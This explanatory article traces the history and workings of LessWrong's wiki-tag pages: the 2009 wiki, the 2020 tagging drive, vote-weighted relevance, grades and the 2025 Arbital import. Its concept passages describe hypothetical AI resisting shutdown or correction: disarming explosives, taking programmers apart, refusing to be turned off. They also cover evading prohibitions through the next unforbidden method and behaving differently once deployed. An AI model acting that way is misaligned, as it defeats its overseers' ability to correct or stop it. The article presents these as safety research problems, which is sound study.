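# LessWrong's wiki-tag pages as a reference for AI alignment concepts

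## What are LessWrong's wiki-tags, and where did they come from?

LessWrong is a public web forum about reasoning and decision-making, and a major outlet for writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the site in 2009 as the successor to a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Ruben Bloom, a member of the site's team who writes as Ruby, says in *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) that Yudkowsky's writing drew in many readers who cared about AI as well as human rationality. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. Users earn points called karma from these votes, and the votes of users with more karma count for more.

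The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a sister site for alignment researchers, with a small and closely vetted membership. The two sites share a codebase and a database, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), part of the Forum's FAQ. The Forum therefore shows LessWrong's concept pages, such as *Wiki/Tagging*, under its own name and with the same edit history.

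A wiki-tag is a page that explains a concept in text that users can edit, and usually lists the posts that users have filed under it. LessWrong's *What's a Wikitag?* (2025) uses functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, as an example. Explaining the theory and listing posts about it on the same page, rather than keeping a separate label for the posts, lets readers go straight from the explanation to the posts. Wiki-only pages have text but no post list, and users cannot apply them to posts as tags.

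LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* page is typical of its alignment pages. The first sentence says that mesa-optimization occurs when a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. The page then cites the main reference work, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and gives the example of natural selection, which optimizes for reproductive fitness but produced humans, who pursue aims of their own. Another paragraph explains the worry for alignment, that a training process may produce a model that optimizes for something its developers did not want. A short history section lists the older names "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" and mentions a 2003 mailing-list message in which Wei Dai raised something similar. The rest of the page lists more than a hundred posts with their dates, points, comment counts and lengths, in an order that depends on users' votes.

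The explanation on a wiki-tag page is a distillation, a rewrite of research that others can understand faster than the original texts. These explanations go back to a wiki that users built in 2009, and the lists of posts go back to a tagging system that the LessWrong team built in 2020.

### The 2009 wiki

A user called ciphergoth set up the first lasting LessWrong wiki in the forum's first year, arguing that the site was "very likely impenetrable to the newcomer". Regulars used terms such as "one-boxing" and "cached thoughts" without explaining them. In *Rationalist wiki, redux* (2009), ciphergoth proposed a lasting collection of definitions and links to support the blog's discussions. Another user, badger, had already started a wiki using TiddlyWiki, a lightweight program, but had found the software too limited. Wikia, a commercial company, hosted the new wiki, which ran on MediaWiki, the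 software behind Wikipedia.

One reader doubted that the forum needed a wiki, since a single page of links to the old blog posts and to Wikipedia might be enough. Another user replied that each post was one author's work on one aspect of a subject, so an article that drew several posts together could be very useful. Badger objected on practical grounds that collecting the references was too much work for one page.

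Within fifteen hours the wiki had over twenty articles and five authors, but no agreed purpose. Ciphergoth raised the question of its purpose in *What isn't the wiki for?* (2009). The founder's primary goal was a glossary that would give newcomers "a fighting chance" of following the conversation. The wiki was not meant for discussion or for advancing new ideas, because the forum was better for both and showed whose ideas they were. It was also not meant to duplicate Wikipedia. For example, Wikipedia had far more detail on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, so the LessWrong article would cover only what Wikipedia would rightly leave out, such as the local habit of calling the puzzle's predictor "Omega" and the links to related posts.

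Anna Salamon, an early contributor, replied with three purposes:

- a landing page that tells newcomers what the community is doing, why they might care, and which past posts bear on their own questions;
- a review for existing members of what people had discussed or worked out, and where;
- a list of open problems and wanted articles, with an index of progress on each.

Salamon's third and most ambitious purpose was for some of the posts to add up to a cumulative project, rather than "a succession of randomly entertaining newspaper articles". Ciphergoth, the founder, accepted the first two purposes but resisted this one, arguing that good articles come from people who feel a need to write them, and seldom from people working down a list. Ciphergoth also doubted that editors could agree on what was missing. Salamon answered that the wiki could report disagreement neutrally, noting what most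 commenters accepted and what they still disputed. She ran a poll, but the count was useless because some voters seem to have voted down the option they disliked as well as voting up the one they preferred. Ciphergoth remained unconvinced but waited to see what people would build.

They built something closer to the glossary. On 22 April 2009, Yudkowsky published a proposal to use the wiki for concepts, one of the earliest posts filed under LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* wiki-tag. The wiki soon moved from Wikia to the site's own hosting, though it still needed a separate login. Some contributors also summarized individual posts. One of them, in a comment on *The Rationalistsphere and the Less Wrong wiki*, described limiting each summary to 70 words, which left room for every main thesis and supporting argument but not for the anecdotes.

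An early user complained that the wiki was nearly all stubs and suggested letting editors earn karma. By 2020 the wiki had grown to about 600 pages and still drew about two thousand page views a day, but it was far less active than the forum.

### The tagging campaign of 2020

Tagging began on 21 March 2020, when the LessWrong team introduced a filter that let readers see more or fewer posts about the coronavirus. The team added more tags in April and opened tag creation to all users on 9 July. On 28 July, Ruby's *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020) called for volunteers and set two goals for the site's ten-year archive: a good tag for every important concept, and relevant tags on every post.

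Ruby argued for the effort on the grounds that intellectual progress needs a "sustained conversation", in which people can find and build on one another's work years later. LessWrong handled short conversations well, but a front-page post got readers and replies for only a week or so before dropping out of sight. Ruby gave the example of anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence as an observer. The site had accumulated 81 posts on the subject over eleven years, but nobody had posted on it for four months, and a reader who became interested that week had no easy way to know the earlier posts existed.

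The anthropics case supports the point well enough, but Ruby's historical parallel is weaker. More than half of the scientists who made major discoveries in the 150 years after the Royal Society's founding were members. Ruby took this as a sign of what a new medium of conversation can do, while granting that causality is hard to prove. But the Society chose its members partly for their achievements, so we would expect a high share even if its meetings and journal had done little.

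Two days later, the researcher Abram Demski added a second reason in *PSA: Tagging is Awesome* (2020). He wrote that people find LessWrong hard to read because of its jargon, and that a tag can both disambiguate a term and gather the material on it. The old wiki had the same purpose, which tags now combined with a list of posts. The team had also noticed the overlap, and wrote in its *Tagging FAQ* (2020) that the system might grow into a combined wiki and tagging system.

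Volunteers in the campaign could pick a concept and search for posts about it, or work through spreadsheets of much-read and high-karma posts and tag each one. One user asked whether this needed specialists, since passers-by could add tags when they noticed gaps. Someone doubted this would work, because taggers left to themselves create several names for one concept, write vague descriptions, and don't go back to old posts when a new tag appears.

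A progress bar on the front page showed how many posts with at least 25 karma had a tag. Hovering over it showed a total of 4,735 posts. The volunteers finished tagging them in August, and the team announced this on August 22.

That figure is a fairly generous measure of coverage. The threshold of 25 was a compromise. Upvotes on the old site had added one point each, while most regular users' votes now added two or more, so good old posts had lower scores than middling new ones. A team member would have preferred a threshold of about 50 for recent posts. A post also counted as done once it had a single tag, and the same team member noted that it was relatively easy to give everything at least one of the six "core tags", broad headings such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling. Most posts ended up with several tags, but a full bar did not mean that a reader could find every post on, say,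 value learning under that tag.

### Importing the old wiki

Once the archive was tagged, the team announced on 12 September 2020 the import of 573 pages (266,000 words) from the old wiki into the main site. The pages would appear in LessWrong's search and gain comments, subscriptions and hover previews (short text shown when a reader points at a link). The team hoped that a busier site would keep the pages up to date.

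Some people had argued against combining wiki pages with tags. Before LessWrong had a tagging system, one contributor wanted to keep them separate because a tag is a list of posts, while a wiki page is text that editors can arrange in much more depth. The team decided that this difference did not justify having two pages on the same idea. The Effective Altruism Forum later copied the arrangement, which the *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* calls "a clever innovation".

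Ruby went through the old pages one by one and sorted them into three groups. The full list is in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*.

| Type of import | Pages | What happened to them | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | Became tags that users can apply to posts | Intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement, superintelligence |
| Merge | 111 | Joined a tag that already covered the concept | Instrumental convergence, orthogonality thesis, mesa-optimization, value learning |
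| Wiki-only | 386 | Kept their text but gained no post list | Utility indifference, Friendly artificial intelligence, mind design space |

About two thirds of the pages became wiki-only. Ruby gave three reasons for withholding a tag: the concept was not notable enough, it overlapped heavily with another, or the page did not cover a concept in the usual sense. Overlap matters most for alignment, where many terms have similar meanings. Ruby preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas, with links from there to the other pages, because three to five nearly identical tags on a post would help nobody. Moderators could reverse any of these decisions with a checkbox. The team had also decided to keep all substantive content, however odd, so the wiki-only list includes both expected utility and trigger warnings for a Harry Potter fan fiction.

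Four of the merged pages cover ideas that come up often in alignment writing. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value instead of having programmers write it down. The fourth page covers mesa-optimization. Users had already made tags for all four ideas by September 2020, so each current page combines a tag with an imported page. Corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) and inner alignment are not on the import list, so their pages did not come from this import.

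Whether a page became a tag doesn't reliably indicate how important its subject is. Timeless decision theory became a tag, while the closely related updateless decision theory became wiki-only. "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's early name for much of what people now call alignment, also became wiki-only, quite possibly because the site already had tags on the same subject, but Ruby did not give reasons for individual pages.

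The import preserved explanations on wiki-only pages such as *Utility indifference* without updating them. That page describes a safeguard for AI, using the example of engineers who surround a computer with explosives in case the AI on it misbehaves. A capable AI would try to disarm the explosives unless its designers had given it a utility function that assigns equal value to the explosives going off and not going off. A copy of LessWrong's *Utility Indifference*, last edited on 22 September 2020, explains this in exactly the same words as the old wiki's page.

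Merges took far more work. A program could copy the old page's revision history onto the tag, but it didn't change the tag's current text. A person then had to combine the two texts, keeping the better version where they conflicted. Volunteers also repaired broken links and rewrote opening paragraphs, because the hover previews display them. On 23 September, when the team launched a dashboard to track the work, 75 of the 111 merges remained.

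In the meantime, some pages appeared to have lost material. One user complained that merging had hidden much of the wiki's content, such as a discussion of manipulative persuasion technology on the "dark arts" page and a passage on online communities on the groupthink page. The user thought that a tag needed only a bare description and that longer explanations belonged on separate wiki-only pages. Ruby disagreed, saying that tag pages were meant to be wiki pages of any depth and that a long text would do no harm because the site would fold most of it behind a "Read More" link. Ruby also said that most of the missing passages were still waiting for someone to merge them, though the revision history made it look as if an editor had cut them on purpose. This explanation fits the way the import worked, but the result for each page depended on the volunteer who merged it.

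The team announced on 24 November 2020 that the import was complete, after dozens of hours of manual cleanup. In the same announcement, Ruby returned to "wiki-tag" as the name for both the system and the individual page, including pages that have no list of posts. Ruby had first used "wiki-tags" and then switched to "twiki", which began as a joke. Users pointed out that TWiki was already a wiki product and that the word's meaning and pronunciation were unclear, and it also did worse in a poll. The site now usually spells the name "wikitag".

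## How does a page define a concept and choose what to read?

When the LessWrong team opened tag creation to all users in July 2020, it gave them a short style guide, *New Tag Guidelines*. It asks for a clear name, an opening sentence that defines the concept, and links to related tags. Examples, introductory readings and quotations are optional. The team also told users not to worry too much about following the guide, because moderators or other users would fix a poor page.

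### The parts of a page

A page's name should be the one most people would search for, so the team prefers "Emotions" to the more technical "Affect". If a word has several meanings, a qualifier follows it in parentheses, as on Wikipedia. One user made a page called "Debate (AI safety technique)", about having AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and then noticed that "AI safety via debate" already existed. A team member suggested that users merge two such tags under the better name if they cover the same concept, or, if the concepts are close but distinct, explain in each description where its tag ends and how it relates to the other. The index now has only "Debate (AI safety technique)".

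The opening sentence repeats the name in bold and defines the concept. The guide's example defines a bucket error as the mistake of lumping together distinct concepts. The description should also include other names for the concept so that searches for them find the page.

The opening paragraph matters most because many readers see nothing else. It is the default hover preview, as LessWrong explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), though users can now write a custom summary to replace it. Someone who sees the word "corrigibility" in a post may read that paragraph and never open the page. But one contributor to the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* guessed that triggering a preview takes a reader 10 to 20 times as much effort as skimming a title, and noted that phones have no hover.

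Tag pages link to related tags in a "See Also" section because people often land on a neighboring concept before they find the one they want. These links also take the place of a formal hierarchy. In the comments on LessWrong's *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, a user reported that a well-known story about AI, "That Alien Message", had the tag for AI boxing (confining an AI system so that it cannot affect the outside world) but was missing from the AI alignment list. A team member replied that the post should have both tags. Most relationships between tags are only "almost hierarchical", so a rule that always applied the broader tag along with the narrower one would often be wrong. Without such a rule, though, a broad tag's list can miss posts that users filed only under a narrower one.

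The optional parts give context that a list of posts cannot. Users could not tag a sequence (an ordered series of posts) or a page on another site, so the guide suggests linking to these in the description. Much of the main work in alignment consists of papers published elsewhere, and even an important paper will not appear on the page unless someone has linked or reposted it.

The guide is looser about tone than Wikipedia's and lets authors write as they would speak, because they are "less constrained to keep everything really defensible". The standard for a first draft is also low. A user who knew very little about category theory, a branch of mathematics, created a tag for it, and another user called the description "completely uninformative and dismissive", then wrote a better one. Others in the discussion defended the first user's decision to write something, arguing that a bad description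 is better than none. That works if a knowledgeable reader soon improves the description, but everyone sees the bad one until then.

### Why tags drift

Many people apply a tag without reading its description or looking at the posts already under it, so its meaning can drift. A contributor to LessWrong's *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* cited the Biology tag, which users had applied to anything involving a biological system, even if it wouldn't interest a biologist. The team mainly addresses this by giving tags names explicit enough that nobody needs the description.

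An explicit name can still be unfamiliar. The creator of a tag called "Coalitional Instincts" chose the term because "tribalism" seemed too narrow, and argued that people are less likely to assume they understand an unusual name. Another user guessed that the unfamiliar name cut the number of people who looked at the tag by a factor of two to five. The creator came to favor renaming it, and the index now lists "Tribalism".

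The boundary between the AI and AI Risk tags also confused people. One user complained that technical work on AI safety wasn't tagged consistently. The answer was that all of it gets the AI tag, but only posts explicitly about risk also get the AI Risk tag. A reader who starts from the AI Risk page could therefore miss technical research that is relevant to risk but doesn't mention it.

### Who may create a tag

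Any user can create a tag, but the LessWrong team reviews each new one and has the final say on which tags exist and what their descriptions contain. The rule of thumb in LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* is that a tag should have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. A tag should not apply to hundreds of posts, because a list that long doesn't help readers find what they need. The team also discourages tags of passing interest and may reject tags on heated political topics.

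Users and moderators apply these limits loosely. In August 2026, LessWrong's index of tags included "Inference Scaling" with two posts and "Acute Risk Period" with one, while "AI Governance" had 1,132. It also had separate tags for "AI arms race" and "AI Racing", and two for information theory that differed only in a capital letter. The "AI Alignment" tag had eight posts, compared with 20,017 for the general "AI" tag.

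A rule that depends on existing posts makes the tags a record of what the forum has written about, which need not match what the field studies. The same index shows how uneven the coverage is:

| Tag | Posts, August 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1,493 | Working out what happens inside a model |
| AI Control | 771 | Keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned |
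| Corrigibility | 216 | Making AI systems accept correction |
| Adversarial Examples | 49 | Inputs designed to make a model fail |
| Machine Unlearning | 15 | Removing particular knowledge or data from a trained model |
| Emergent Misalignment | 14 | Broad misbehavior that follows from narrow training |

Corrigibility has more than four times as many posts on LessWrong as adversarial examples, even though adversarial examples have been a large research area in machine learning for over a decade. These counts reflect the forum's interests more than the size of either literature.

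A tag can also have a low count because nobody has applied it to relevant posts. The team now has a language model apply some tags, mainly the broad core ones, through an account named TagWrong. In LessWrong's *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, the team explained that it could not easily extend this to other tags, because users had not reliably applied most of them to older posts. The team also could not tell whether someone had decided that a tag did not fit a post or nobody had considered it. Missing tags may well explain the count of 14 posts on emergent misalignment as much as a lack of posts does.

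A concept with too few posts can still have a wiki-only page. Users have been able to create these pages since 2025, and the LessWrong team recommends them for ideas too specific to apply to posts.

### How votes choose and order the posts

Each pairing of a post with a tag has its own relevance score, separate from the post's karma. It works as follows:

1. A user applies a tag to a post, which counts as an upvote on the tag's relevance to that post.
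2. Other users can vote the relevance up or down, with a normal or a strong vote.
3. The site weights each vote by the voter's karma and adds up the results, counting downvotes as negative.
4. The post keeps the tag as long as the sum is above zero.
5. The tag's page lists its posts from the highest sum to the lowest, unless the reader chooses another order.

The weights are the same as for votes on posts. According to a help page by jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000.

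The following example uses invented posts and votes with the real weights. Three posts have the corrigibility tag, and two more people then vote.

| Post | Votes so far | Score | New vote | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad essay on AI risk that mentions corrigibility | Strong upvote from a user with 1,200 karma (+6) | 6 | None | 6 |
| Careful explanation of corrigibility | Normal upvotes from two users with 2,000 karma each (+2, +2) | 4 | Strong upvote from a user with 30,000 karma (+10) | 14 |
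| Post about an AI system's off switch | Normal upvote from a user with 1,500 karma (+2) | 2 | Normal downvote from a user with 1,100 karma (−2) | 0 |

The essay starts at the top of the list, although only one person has voted for it. The strong upvote moves the explanation from second place to first, and the downvote removes the off-switch post from the list. Nine new users would have to upvote the essay to put it back on top, since each adds only one point. A high score therefore does not show how many people agree. The weights also reflect a user's standing on the forum, which is not the same as knowledge of corrigibility.

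A user cannot remove a post from a tag alone if others' votes for it carry more weight. In the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, a user wanted to separate logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows) from logical induction (a particular method of handling it). The user created a tag for logical uncertainty and downvoted the posts that did not belong under logical induction, but could not remove them alone. A team member offered to add votes. The team can also overrule the votes, for example when it splits a tag in two.

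According to LessWrong's *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging*, voters scoring a post under a tag should consider both how well the tag applies and how good and important the post is as a representative of it. The best explanation of a concept should score high, and a post that uses the concept alongside many others should score lower. This helps readers who want an introduction, if voters follow the guidance rather than just upvoting posts they like.

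### The case for a median

Soon after the April 2020 launch, the team asked users whether to replace the sum. Both options in LessWrong's *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)* start from the problem that popular posts are not always relevant. The team's example was "Meditations on Moloch", a widely read essay that touches on economics but should not come first on an economics page.

Under the alternative, each voter would put a post into one of five relevance categories. The median vote, still weighted by karma, would decide the post's category. The page would list the "Top" posts first, then "High", "Medium" and "Low", and sort by karma within each group.

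The team member who proposed this argued that one careful user could then order a whole page. In the invented example, a single user could put the posts in the right order immediately by rating the explanation "Top" and the essay "Low". When votes are summed, that user can cast only a small or a big vote, and can hardly move a newly tagged post to the bottom without removing it. People also tend to vote on whether a post should be higher or lower than it is now, so their votes can become wrong as the scores change. The proposer expected at least half of tag pages to attract few voters, and thought that summed votes would order posts on those pages worse than karma alone.

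The summed system, however, already existed and users understood it, while the new one would take about a week to build. Multicore, one of the most active taggers, raised further objections in the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*. Voters could still vote strategically. Someone who preferred a 50-karma post to a 150-karma one might rate the popular post "High" instead of "Top" to keep it below the other. A single vote would either change nothing or move a post a long way. A troll could also put a tag on many unrelated posts and rate them all "Top", whereas sums become more stable as votes accumulate. Multicore thought these problems roughly balanced the benefits and had no strong preference.

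The team kept the sum. For narrow alignment concepts, the proposer's worry about pages with few voters seems to me more serious than the risk of vandalism, because tagging activity is public and moderators can reverse it, but missing votes are harder to supply. Multicore had similarly argued for more voting, because one person can create a tag, describe it well and find the posts, but putting them in a decent order takes votes from several people. Multicore thought voting was especially important for crowded tags such as AI Risk, where few readers will look far down the list.

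### What the grades promise

The team introduced grades in July 2020 to help readers find the best tags and volunteers find the ones that needed work. These are the criteria in LessWrong's current grading scheme:

| Grade | What the tag needs | What a reader can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Nothing, since every tag starts here | Perhaps a few related posts, with little or no explanation |
| C-Class | An adequate basic description and usually 5–10 decent posts | A basic idea of the concept, but not necessarily the key readings |
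| B-Class | A clear name, a great explanation and great posts | A clear explanation and the best or latest posts |
| A-Class | All of this, plus a lively text, a good order from relevance votes, links to related tags and guidance on what to read | A terrific resource on a valuable topic |

A fifth label, "Flagged", marks duplicates and possibly unsuitable topics. The first version of the grading system also had a "Featured" grade for outstanding A-Class tags, and it defined A-Class more specifically. Newcomers should be able to understand the concept quickly and find the most important posts, and people who already knew the concept should be able to find the latest significant contributions.

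Only moderators can change a grade, though users can ask them to. None of the criteria requires an expert to check that the explanation is correct. The standard also rises with the importance of the topic. When a user proposed an A for the Heuristics and Biases page, the team member assigning grades held back because the topic was so central to the site. The user suggested that the grade was really a "neglected-o-meter", a measure of how far a page fell short of what it ought to be. The team member agreed, but also wanted it to reflect absolute quality. A page graded B on a central alignment concept may therefore be better than a page graded A on an obscure one. A Stub grade is even harder to interpret because it was the default, and most tags still had it when the team published the scheme, whether or not anyone had looked at them.

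## What did the import of Arbital change?

Yudkowsky and a programmer named Alexei started Arbital in 2015 as a website for explaining difficult ideas. They meant it to succeed Wikipedia, with pages that each taught one concept. It never attracted enough writers, but Yudkowsky wrote a large body of alignment articles on it. In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved those articles into its own wiki, along with several of Arbital's features. The import added long, argued explanations by a few researchers alongside the shorter tag descriptions that volunteers had written. It also let users write their own version of a page instead of editing the existing one.

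### Why Arbital stopped

Yudkowsky proposed the project to Alexei in the summer of 2014. Alexei looked at earlier attempts to organize knowledge online, found "a huge graveyard of projects", and declined. In January 2015, with no better startup ideas, Alexei agreed. The fullest account of what followed is Alexei's *Arbital postmortem*, which Yudkowsky and two other team members reviewed.

Yudkowsky designed the product and Alexei wrote the code. They planned to solve online explanation first and then move on to debate, notifications, ratings and karma. The software would choose a sequence of pages for each reader based on what they already knew.

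The Arbital team most wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought a site with only AI safety articles, mostly by Yudkowsky, would not win general acceptance. In 2016 they therefore turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. People liked the idea, but it took Alexei some time to realize that they all wanted to read such explanations and almost none would write them. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. The team put a lot of work into arranging pages by prerequisite but had only about 30 pages to test the system on.

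In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Alexei attributed Arbital's failure to a shortage of writers. A good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, so paying people would not scale. He contrasted writing wiki pages with answering questions, which takes little time and brings instant credit.

Some readers blamed the site instead. They said that they had thought it was invite-only, that comments needed approval, and that pages could take 30 seconds to load. Alexei conceded that the team had probably been too closed. But he pointed out that it had also approached people who were excited about the platform and already spent much of their time blogging, and had got little from them, so barriers to entry don't explain the problem very well. The team tried debate next, and then Alexei worked alone on a blogging platform. He gave up at the end of 2017 and arranged to hand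 the software to MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

The shortage hurt the alignment articles less because Yudkowsky was still writing them in 2017. Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also contributed to the site.

### What LessWrong took over

By 2025 nobody could register on Arbital or log in, and pages loaded slowly if they loaded at all. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky alone had written about 250,000 words, mostly on alignment-related subjects. That is nearly as much text as the entire old wiki the team had imported in 2020.

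Anyone may propose edits to the imported pages, but the team set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to the good ones, especially those in a single author's voice. This protects a coherent argument from piecemeal rewriting, but it also makes it harder for someone who disagrees with the argument to change the page.

After the import, commenters on LessWrong found a page whose mathematical notation had not copied correctly. They also found that the search box for adding tags to a post missed imported pages that nobody had edited since the move. Adding a space at the end of a paragraph on such a page seemed to make it appear in the search.

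On at least one important page, Arbital's text replaced the site's own. The edit log of the Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* page includes a version labeled "LW Wiki", which RobertM of the LessWrong team marked as deleted on 19 February 2025. The page's main text is now the long Arbital article.

### The reading list

Arbital's pages had no set reading order, so the LessWrong team made one for about twenty pages that it found engaging and valuable. It ordered them by its own taste and by feedback from paid test readers, putting the best pages early except where a reader would need another page first. The team published the list both as a wiki page and as a post called *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025).

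The finished list has 38 entries in two tiers of 19. The team describes Tier 1 as "a good reading experience" and Tier 2 as equally careful work that is less accessible or of less general interest. These entries give an idea of the contents:

| Page | Tier | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest unblocked strategy | 1 | An AI that may not use one harmful method will look for the next best method that nobody thought to forbid |
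| Context disaster | 1 | An AI may behave well in training and badly in deployment, when it is much smarter |
| Epistemic and instrumental efficiency | 1 | A precise sense of "smarter than you": the agent never makes a mistake that you could predict |
| Mild optimization | 1 | An AI that someone asks to paint a car pink paints it and stops, without chasing a slightly better score |
| Edge instantiation | 2 | The option that scores highest on an AI's goals will tend to be an extreme that people find weird |
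| Low impact | 2 | An AI can avoid large bad effects partly by avoiding large effects of any kind |

The list includes topics outside alignment. Tier 1 ends with two entries on Bayes' theorem and one on the economics of unemployment, and Tier 2 opens with three on pure mathematics. "Advanced agent properties" appears in both tiers.

According to a footnote, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or the order. The list is therefore the LessWrong team's opinion of which Arbital pages are worth reading, though the title could easily suggest otherwise. The list covers only some of the alignment articles, and readers can reach the rest through links or the Concepts page, LessWrong's index of its wiki-tags.

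### An Arbital page beside a tag description

A tag description can be a single sentence, like the one for LessWrong's own wiki and tagging tag, which only names the features that the posts are about. Longer descriptions, such as the one for mesa-optimization, define the term, cite the main paper and give an example. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, the fifth entry on the reading list, is a continuous argument of nearly 800 words about how to build an AI that accepts correction.

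The opening sentence does define the problem as building an agent that reasons about itself the way its programmers reason about it from the outside. The programmers think the AI is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes, and that it should ask before doing anything drastic. The author then writes out such an agent's thoughts in the first person ("my design may contain errors"). The rest of the page is in the voice of someone on the project, who writes about what "we" want and might try.

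The argument goes through two attempts at a solution:

1. An agent with the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, will not want anyone to change that goal.
2. Suppose the designers make the agent uncertain about its goal. In the simplest design it weighs up the possibilities, finds the action with the highest expected value, and goes ahead without asking.
3. Suppose they also tell the agent that the right goal depends on the programmers. A sufficiently advanced agent could then take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update its goal, and again go ahead.

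In both attempts the agent trusts its own formula for learning what to do. The author wants an agent that allows for the formula itself being wrong, in some sense that isn't just one more uncertainty to average over. Such an agent would let the programmers watch and correct it, even after it had worked out what they would probably say.

The main corrigibility page on the Alignment Forum has a more concrete example. An agent wants to make people happy and has concluded that either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant gives the most pleasure. When people resist the opiate, the agent learns from their reaction and gives them the stimulant instead, but it would still resist being turned off.

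The shorter page expresses the hope that corrigibility has a simple core, which would be the same for aliens building an AI or for an AI building another one. But an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might apply the same principle in unforeseen ways once it was smarter, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for this in advance. The page therefore recommends specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the general principle as a second line of defense.

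A newcomer learns much more from this than from a definition, including why the obvious fixes fail, but it gives only one side of an argument. A reader of the page asked whether an agent would really take its programmers apart if it thought most mistakes about its goal would be disastrous, since it might take only small steps until it knew more. The page shows no reply.

The site's design did not suit debate at first. A LessWrong user wanted to dispute parts of another imported page, "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals". The comment button hid the article and showed an invitation to ask questions and propose changes. A team member agreed that the wording focused too much on proposing changes.

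### Lenses, summaries and redlinks

A lens is an alternative version of a wiki page that readers open from a tab beside the main text. The LessWrong team calls lenses "opinionated tabs". Readers can link directly to a particular lens.

Users disagreed about what the word "lens" implies. One took a lens to be a particular person's view of a subject, such as Yudkowsky's view of a concept. Another understood lenses as versions for different audiences, such as one for machine-learning programmers and one for professors of decision theory. The software allows both uses, but a version for beginners should agree with the main text, while a personal view may contradict it.

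The other new features deal mostly with links between pages:

- **Summaries.** A writer can give a page several custom summaries, which then appear as titled tabs in its hover preview. On the original Arbital, the preview also included a page's lenses, so readers could choose the summary that suited them.
- **Redlinks.** A link to a wiki page that doesn't exist yet appears in red. Writers on Arbital used these links to mark a concept that still needed an explanation.
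- **Wiki-only pages.** The team let users create these pages because most Arbital articles made more sense in this form than as tags.

The team also brought back claims, which are statements that readers can assign a probability to, and let readers add reactions to particular passages. It kept Arbital's guided reading paths and prerequisite lists only on the imported pages, and nobody can add them to new ones. These features were meant to fit a sequence of pages to each reader, but now they mainly show how Arbital arranged its material.

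### Likes and the Concepts page

Users could previously vote on individual edits to a wiki page. The team had hoped this would reward good contributors, but it "didn't quite work out", and the votes gave readers no way to judge the page itself. The 2025 update replaced these votes with likes for pages and lenses. Likes are public, don't affect anyone's karma, and carry the weight of the user's strong vote.

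The Concepts page orders pages by likes, using the highest score among a page's main text and its lenses rather than their sum. In LessWrong's example, Page A has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, so it comes before Page B, which has 40. A copy of alexei's *Arbital* (2016), a page about the Arbital site, has 4 points for the main text and 12 for a lens comparing Arbital with Wikipedia, so its position depends on the lens's score.

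One user objected that this order buried heavily used tags. "Rationality Quotes" had 136 posts but a score of zero, because nobody had written a good article for it, and it took many clicks to reach. The user suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score from likes and t is the number of tagged posts. "Rationality Quotes" would then get 10 × 146 = 1,460, ahead of a page with 40 points and ten posts, which would get 50 × 20 = 1,000. The user admitted that readers would find the formula opaque.

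A team member replied that having many posts is a consideration but shouldn't by itself put a page near the top. People can like a page for any reason, including its posts or the importance of the concept. The team member also said that much of the current score came from them and Ben Pace, another member of the team, after they went through the pages together. "Rationality Quotes" had not seemed worth boosting.

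The reply is a reasonable defense of likes in general, but two staff members largely chose the early order of the index. A high position at that time meant that they thought a page deserved attention, and was only weak evidence that readers had found the explanation useful.

### The dispute over parallel versions

The idea of several versions of one page had already come up in an exchange in *Proposal* (2024). Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, wanted the site to produce more writing like that of Gwern Branwen, an essayist who keeps revising the pages of a personal website. Those pages stay current and serve as stable references, whereas forum posts are tied to the time they were published. Habryka thought importing Arbital would be a natural occasion to encourage this kind of writing.

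Branwen knew of no wiki with parallel versions that had really succeeded, and cited Arbital among the failures. Wikis usually have so few editors that dividing them among versions leaves every version poor, and their writers soon lose interest. Successful wikis tend to have one consensus text, which a small group mostly writes and controls. Video-game fan wikis, for instance, depend on a few enthusiasts.

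But Branwen didn't think an ordinary wiki would suit LessWrong either. People write there for personal reasons, and an anonymous summary brings them little reward. Others may also delete the parts they cared about, which is one reason Branwen stopped editing Wikipedia. Branwen proposed a consensus entry that anyone could edit, followed on the same page by signed entries that only their authors could edit. A user might start with a short note or a criticism and add to it over the years. If other people accepted the material, someone could copy it into the consensus entry.

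Habryka mainly objected that people divide up a subject differently. Game wikis do well because programmers have already divided the game into levels, enemies and attacks. Shared wikis tend to decay when their subject can be divided in many ways. Authors can choose the concepts in a personal wiki, but not when they write a signed entry under someone else's heading.

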